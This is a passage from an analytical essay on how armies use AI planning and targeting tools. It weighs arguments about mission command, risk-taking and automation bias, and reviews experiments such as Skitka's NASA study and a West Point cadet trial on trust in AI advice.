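The closest military equivalent is a sales claim by Scale AI, whose *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises AI agents it has supplied to American commands in the Pacific and Europe. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), the figure comes from tests by an unnamed defense research organization, in which teams using AI finished mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with equal or better results. But the advertisement applies the figure to all planning time. If mission analysis takes six hours of a 24-hour process, the saving is about two hours, or 9 percent of the total, and it comes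 from the step that Rose least wants to shorten.

### Which objections survive better models

The slop argument has weakened most because it rests on error rates, which have fallen a good deal since early 2025. Rose's example of ChatGPT misjudging winning poker hands shows a limit of that year's product, not a permanent one. The concern about checking still holds, because someone has to find the remaining mistakes. If a model makes fewer mistakes but produces five times as many plans, the total amount of checking may rise.

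The data argument is partly right. A language model doesn't need thousands of recorded battles to draft an order, because it can work from manuals, maps and the unit's own reports. But predicting which of two plans will win is much harder without reliable examples of plans that won and lost. The shortage of such examples also makes it hard to find out whether AI improves decisions at all. Myers (2026), in *The Army wants its units to use more data*, reported in November that many units are not built to supply better records.

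The argument about mental models is the strongest, although its breaching example combines two tasks, a count and a judgment. Software connected to the ammunition records can count smoke rounds more reliably than a tired captain. Deciding whether the breach is worth committing the battery requires a judgment about future needs, which the staff will have to make again when the enemy does something unexpected. People who worked through the first plan should be better able to change it.

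One reply is that commanders have always relied on analysis they didn't do themselves. Pfaff (2026), writing for the Army War College, treats AI as redistributing thought across people, data and models, and would judge the arrangement by how well it suits the situation. This is a good way to frame the problem, but a staff officer's analysis differs from a model's. An officer who has counted the enemy's guns understands the enemy better and will still be in the room when the plan fails. If software does the counting, the people in the headquarters may learn nothing from it. No published exercise seems to have measured how much understanding headquarters lose this way.

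Rose's main remedy is to use AI for products that are tedious to make and easy to check. A commander may decide in seconds to send drones to a different area, but an intelligence team then needs well over an hour to redraw the chart that shows which sensor covers which area and when. A team in the 11th Airborne Division built a tool to draft that chart. Rose would also use AI to draft the passenger lists for a helicopter assault and, eventually, to write a first draft of the matrix that coordinates a whole operation, which the staff would then wargame itself. He also wants the training centers to collect better data, in scenarios closer to the wars the Army expects.

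Mingus and Daker would presumably welcome all of these tools. But they disagree with Rose about whether sorting through data is clerical work that gets in the way of understanding or is how officers come to understand a situation. It is probably some of each, and the mix will vary by task.

### One adviser for every commander

Rose worries about what AI does inside one headquarters. In *Tolstoy's Complaint*, published by the Modern War Institute, Captain Theo Lipsky, who teaches at West Point, considers what happens when all of them use it. The title refers to the novelist's experience as a young artillery officer at Sevastopol in the Crimean War. Tolstoy came to believe that commanders see patterns where there are none and take credit for accidents. He thought that countless small causes decide battles, and that the people closest to the fighting see the most of them. Lipsky gives three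 reasons to doubt that AI could solve this problem by gathering all the small causes, which no general could do.

Giving every commander the same model is a form of centralization, even if generals give no more orders than before. Doctrine values mission command partly because it draws on the ingenuity of subordinates, and they contribute less ingenuity if they all consult the same model.

If commanders all rely on the same model, they could all make the same mistake at once. Suppose, as a simplification, that ten company commanders each have a one-in-five chance of mistaking an enemy feint for the main attack. If they judge independently, two of them will be wrong on average, and the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten instead follow a single model with the same error rate, the average is still two, but one time in five all ten are wrong. The real difference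 would be smaller, because commanders who attended the same schools and read the same manuals are never fully independent, and the model would receive different reports from each company. But an enemy who learned what causes the model to err could deceive everyone who relies on it.

Lipsky's second reason is that models extend old patterns and their output sounds confident. Given incomplete reports, a model might fill in the gaps and predict an enemy move that a sergeant on the ground can see is not happening. Lipsky concedes that human commanders make the same mistakes, so the objection depends on whether models make more of them than commanders do, and whether anyone listens to the sergeant.

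The third reason is that leaders may defer to a machine because its calculations seem impartial. The other two arguments depend heavily on this one, because if officers treat a shared model as one source of advice among several, it centralizes very little and they can discard its false patterns.

A wargame at the Army War College in July 2025 gave an example of such deference. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team of officers who had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team asked for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. When the players noticed the flaw half an hour later, one said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They also call their evidence anecdotal, and officers can become just as attached to a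 bad first plan from a colonel. Their advice is sensible in either case: planners should think about a problem before putting it to the software, and stop using the software when they no longer understand their own plan.

Lipsky would keep AI to simple, repetitive tasks such as forecasting fuel needs, and have officers prove throughout their careers that they can plan without it. Lipsky would also deliberately give leaders on exercise a model that hallucinates, and grade them on whether they notice when it describes the battlefield incorrectly. George Marshall and Joseph Stilwell did something similar at the Infantry School between the world wars, when they gave students bad maps to prepare them for the confusion of combat.

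The proposal is cheap and would produce evidence that the Army lacks. But if the model is wrong half the time, officers will learn to ignore it, which won't help them when they later receive a good one. The errors should therefore be rare and plausible, and the graders should also count how often an officer rejects correct advice.

### Whether AI can serve mission command

Colonel Adam Ropelewski is more hopeful. He argues in the Modern War Institute's journal that AI can improve shared understanding and relieve leaders of routine work, leaving them freer to act within the commander's intent. Junior leaders also improve the tools. In recent exercises, soldiers have used new systems in the field, recorded what failed and briefed the developers. Ropelewski thinks China will struggle to match this because its leaders do not trust subordinates enough to let them use AI freely.

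Experience supports the point about soldiers improving the tools. Ropelewski bases the claim that AI improves understanding largely on a 2021 Army concept paper that predicted it would. The argument about China could also be reversed. An army that distrusts its junior officers might gain more from AI, because software could give its generals some of the local knowledge they now lack. Ropelewski suggests that the training centers assess how much units depend on the software, to catch overreliance among American officers.

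AI's effect on mission command depends largely on how headquarters use the information it provides. The captain from the river crossing, for example, might come upon an enemy battery on the move. If AI at brigade headquarters spots the guns first and sends their position forward, the captain can act sooner and with better information. But the same information also lets the brigade commander direct the attack from a screen and demand a report every ten minutes to keep it current.

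Rose expects headquarters to yield to that temptation, as he thinks they have with earlier information technology. He prefers an old doctrine in which commanders list, before a battle, the few facts that would change their decisions, and subordinates report only those. William Slim, who commanded a British army in Burma, ordered his staff never to interrupt his eight hours of sleep. By this standard, a commander who receives too much information has not delegated enough, and software that processes more of it does not fix that.

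Others think AI could reduce the burden. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* proposes that software condense reports going up the chain of command and guidance going down it, so that each level sees only what it needs. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) contends that oversized headquarters threaten mission command, and that AI agents could take over routine staff tasks. Smaller staffs would fit Rose's history, in which Slim's brigades managed with a major, a captain, a few clerks and some liaison officers.

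The Army could test these claims by counting how many reports battalions send, and how often their brigade changes the battalions' plans, before and after the brigade receives AI tools. Soldiers are already trying such tools in exercises, so the Army could collect these figures at little cost.

### Would AI have advised against Marathon and D-Day?

Decentralized command also relies on leaders who accept risk. In a December 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, Antonio Salinas and David Gioe fear that AI will discourage leaders from taking risks because it favors options with a high probability of success. Their examples of risky decisions include Marathon, where about 10,000 Athenians and allies left high ground to charge more than 20,000 Persians, and D-Day, which Eisenhower launched during a brief break in bad weather. They believe a decision-support system would have advised against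 both.

Nobody can know what such a system would have recommended, but the paper's own account includes reasons to recommend the attack. The Athenians had heavier armor and an advantage at close quarters, while the Persians relied on arrows and cavalry, so closing the distance quickly favored the Athenians. A model that compared only troop numbers would have missed this, but one that included equipment and tactics might not have.

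D-Day is an even weaker example. Eisenhower knew about the 36-hour break because the Allies had weather data from the Atlantic. The Germans lacked it, expected the storm to last, and relaxed. Waiting was also risky, since each day gave the defenders more time to prepare and the secret more time to leak. Better information made the bold choice possible, which supports Salinas and Gioe's own concession that AI may sometimes enable audacity by giving commanders the confidence to take a risk.

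Whether planning software recommends cautious plans depends partly on what its designers set it to maximize. Suppose a bold attack has a 30 percent chance of a gain worth ten points, and a safe one has an 80 percent chance of a gain worth two. A system that ranks plans by probability of success picks the safe attack. One that multiplies probability by value picks the bold attack, which scores 3 against 1.6. Salinas and Gioe accept that algorithms reflect the priorities of the institutions that build them, so an army that wants bolder advice can have its software designed to give it.

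Wilcox and Metcalf describe an exercise in which student strategists used the AI model Donovan while preparing a response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students settled on a policy far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. Neither the students nor the model brought up Taiwan, and Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about the unforeseen. That conclusion seems too strong, because the facilitator had seen students leave out Taiwan ever since it faded from the news, and a single omission by a 2024 model is weak evidence of what later models can do.

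Salinas and Gioe add a caveat about their choice of battles. People remember the gambles that paid off, but Gallipoli, Operation Market Garden and Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union were also bold, and they failed. A fair test would have to include the disasters that more cautious advice might have prevented.

Their best argument, which doesn't depend on the ancient examples, concerns what happens after a failed operation. Investigators may find that the software had advised against it. Commanders who lose can point to the software's recommendation if they followed it, but must explain themselves if they overrode it. Officers who see this happen a few times will learn to comply, whatever the doctrine on initiative, and an enemy with similar software may learn to predict them. Salinas and Gioe therefore want systems to display their assumptions and the gaps in their data, and they want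 the Army not to punish officers in evaluations and promotions simply for disagreeing with a machine.

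## Automation bias and soldiers' trust in AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence indicates that it is wrong. It is less deliberate than an officer following software to protect their career, and it leads to two kinds of error.

A commission error is acting on a wrong output. For example, the software labels a tractor as a howitzer, and the officer approves the strike even though the drone video plainly shows a tractor. An omission error is failing to act because the software raised no alarm. The guns are visible under their netting, but the software has not flagged them, so the officer moves on to the next image.

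Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

Justified trust means relying on a system as much as its performance in similar conditions warrants. It can still lead to a wrong answer: if an officer follows a well-tested detector, has no evidence against it and turns out to be wrong, that is bad luck. In the Minab school strike, reviewers showed automation bias if they had newer satellite images at hand and didn't look because Maven had recommended the target. If they had only the outdated record, the main failure was in keeping the records.

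### Hawkins's dilemma

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, who works on AI and data strategy for the Army's command software, describes a choice between two bad outcomes. Soldiers who distrust a system won't use it, which wastes the Army's money, while soldiers who trust it lose the ability or the inclination to second-guess it. As an example of such trust, Hawkins recalls that his mother once took a paperback to a cashier, who told her it cost more than a thousand dollars. When she objected, the cashier shrugged and pointed to the monitor.

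Most AI output is harder to judge than this price, which anyone can see is absurd. Hawkins points out that the person working with an AI system rarely has the expertise to audit it. He thinks explanations from the software would be of limited help, since even experts may struggle to understand its inner workings. Commanders also have less time to follow the software's reasoning as the decision cycle gets shorter.

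The dilemma is real for people who must trust or distrust a system as a whole, but less severe for those who can vary their trust from case to case. A targeting cell could accept most detections made in clear daylight and check every one made through snow. But someone must first measure the software's accuracy in both conditions and tell the cell the results, and the cell must have time for the checks.

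### Passing the buck

In the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, Michael Hay, a research psychologist at the Center for the Army Profession and Leadership, looks at how soldiers come to trust software too much. He names three vulnerabilities: passing the buck, accept-and-forget thinking and mental dependency.

Passing the buck means shifting responsibility to the machine, often without noticing. Like Salinas and Gioe, Hay thinks that career worries encourage it.

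An older laboratory experiment, described in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives this idea some support. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, watching gauges and a map and pressing buttons when certain events occurred. Half had a computer aid that announced the events. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid was not. Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave false instructions on another six.

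Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with following false instructions was fairly strong, at 0.66. But the students answered that question afterward, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

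### Accept-and-forget thinking

Hay uses the term "accept-and-forget thinking" for automation bias in a hurried headquarters, where leaders assume the output has already been vetted and move on. Hay attributes omission errors largely to information overload. But the students in Skitka's study had only a small screen to watch, and those with an automated aid still missed events that students without it nearly always caught. People seem to look less carefully once they expect a machine to alert them.

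The same experiment shows why armies will want such aids anyway. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84. Those with the aid got roughly 11 more ordinary events right, but about six fewer of the 12 on which it failed. The aid is therefore a net benefit if every event counts the same, but not if an error it causes does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary miss. The difference can be far larger than that in targeting, as when the error is striking a school and the miss is overlooking a howitzer.

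Hay's main evidence comes from a NASA flight simulator. According to Hay, airline crews with electronic checklists followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper ones, and talked less before deciding. The description matches a simulation that Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani ran at NASA's Ames Research Center in 1990. Degani and Palmer (1991) reported in *Electronic checklists* that 12 crews from one airline flew a routine trip of four short legs.

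Segal (1994) reused the videotapes and describes the design in detail in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*. Four of the two-pilot crews had a paper checklist. Another four had a touch screen. A pilot tapped each item, and the computer then checked that the crew had done it. For the remaining four, the computer scanned the aircraft by itself and marked finished items in green, so the pilots dealt only with those it found undone or could not sense.

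*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) analyzed a part of the flight that involved shutting down an engine. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 75 percent of crews with the automated checklist made the wrong choice, compared with 25 percent of crews with paper. Each group had only four crews, so the difference was three crews against one. If the type of checklist made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in four. The result is a weak basis for predicting how a brigade staff will behave.

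Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information when they rely on the checklist for the aircraft's condition instead of reading the aircraft's own systems. This fits Hay's statement that the crews talked less. A targeting officer can make the same mistake by reading the label on a yellow box without studying the image inside it.

Segal was interested in what pilots learn by watching each other. In one incident report, a pilot lifted the first officer's hand to see which radio frequency the officer had selected, and found that it was the wrong one. Segal warns that compact displays and controls can hide such mistakes from the rest of the crew. Headquarters may have a similar problem, because colleagues can see an officer plot enemy guns in the wrong place on a wall map, but few of them will notice a wrong click.

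### Mental dependency

Hay's third concern is that soldiers who constantly rely on AI will gradually stop thinking critically. Amanda Collazzo raised the same concern in *Warfare at the Speed of Thought*, which MWI published in February 2025. Hay cites early studies in which people who relied heavily on AI put less effort into solving problems, and others in which people using generative AI produced more polished but more similar work. Lipsky fears the same uniformity among commanders who share a model.

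Defense One (2026) reports that a paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory similarly concluded that language models can make their users reason more alike. One of its authors, the computer scientist Morteza Dehghani, added that the models remove clues about who wrote a text. A commander may know, for example, that one intelligence officer is always alarmed and another never is. If both send their reports through the same model, the commander may no longer be able to tell which of them is worried.

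Of Hay's three vulnerabilities, mental dependency has the least evidence, at least for soldiers. Skills fade over months or years, but most experiments last an hour or two. To measure the loss, the Army would have to test the same officers repeatedly, without their software, over several assignments.

### What officers and cadets say

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 officers about AI at the war colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. In November he surveyed nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains future officers at civilian universities. Kahn and colleagues, summarizing his research, write that military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a conservative view of how the armed forces should use and oversee it. Cadets were optimistic about what AI could do and discerning about its use. Lushenko's article *Trust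 But Verify*, in the Modern War Institute's 2025 collection, discusses soldiers' trust in AI.

These groups are at opposite ends of an officer's career, and neither includes the sergeants and captains who will handle most of the software's output. The officer sample is also small. Even a random sample of 100 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

A larger problem is that sensible attitudes may not lead to sensible behavior. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid, judging its instructions to be right about 82 percent of the time when the true figure was 94 percent, but they still obeyed most of the false ones.

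### The experiment with West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues therefore measured what people did. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether the aircraft in each picture was friendly or hostile by comparing its wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape with a guide. After answering, they usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

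In the easier rounds, where participants could find the answer by looking carefully, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice less than half as often as the public did (3.9 percent of trials compared with 9.0 percent). These figures include trials in which the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

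Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when testing was described as still under way, while the public made almost no distinction. Paying attention to testing is a large part of justified trust. In this experiment, though, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a company's exaggerated claims might have persuaded the cadets just as well.

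The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups were more prone to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. But they apparently counted every easy round with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched the person's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so the expected number of such rounds is about 524, close to the 516 in the analysis. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

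The comparison between the groups has other weaknesses. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part. The public answered three years earlier, mostly before ChatGPT existed. The cadets were also much better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent right in practice against the public's 52 percent. Kahn and colleagues suspect West Point's training made the difference but say they cannot prove it.

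### From a survey to a battle

The cadets spent about 12 minutes on the survey and were not in combat. Hay expects tired and frightened soldiers to accept the machine's answer because it is the easiest one available. The Vincennes crew, also under stress, did the opposite. A survey taken in calm conditions therefore may not show even whether soldiers under fire will trust AI too much or too little.

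The experiment may also have made the cadets look more careful than they would be with real software, because the advice was wrong about half the time and gave them little reason to relax. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If so, officers may be most at risk with a very accurate system that occasionally fails.

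The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas in Maven the box is already on the image when the officer looks at it. Asking officers to make their own identification first, at least for a sample of targets, might be a simple way to reduce commission errors, though it would take time and lengthen approval queues. It would not help with omission errors, which the experiment did not test, because officers would still see only the images that the software had selected.

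### Remedies

Hay wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centers. Researchers would vary sleep, stress and the pace of operations, and record how soldiers respond to the AI. They would also compare ways of presenting its output, such as confidence scores, ranked lists and colored indicators. These experiments would provide evidence that laboratory studies of students cannot. If tired staffs accepted twice as many false detections, the Army could limit their hours or require a rested officer to approve strikes.

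Such trials would be hard to run well, and no exercise can reproduce the fear of being killed. Good software seldom errs, so the researchers would have to plant mistakes, much as Lipsky proposes to do in training. They would need roughly 200 planted errors in each group to reliably tell staffs that accept 10 percent of false detections from those that accept 20 percent. A single brigade would probably become suspicious long before seeing that many, so the Army would have to combine results from many exercises while the software kept changing.

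In the meantime, Hay recommends that leaders question AI output in front of their subordinates and that units practice working without it, as they practice with map and compass in case GPS fails. Such practice prepares soldiers for an outage, which they will notice, but does less to prepare them for a system that seems to be working but is wrong.

Some obvious safeguards did poorly when Skitka tested them on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify every instruction, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors. Trained officers may do better than students, but the Army should not assume that requiring a second person to sign the approval form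 will catch mistakes. To catch omissions, a headquarters could give some of the raw video to an analyst who cannot see the software's boxes, and compare the results.

Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry argue in the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) that the Pentagon is not ready for generative AI. Waiting for results from trials like Hay's would keep staffs from building habits around tools that nobody has tested under field conditions. Staffs would still be open to automation bias from image classifiers and ordinary software, since the bias can occur without AI, as it did with NASA's checklists. Soldiers also need some practice with a model to learn where it fails, and a complete ban would delay that.
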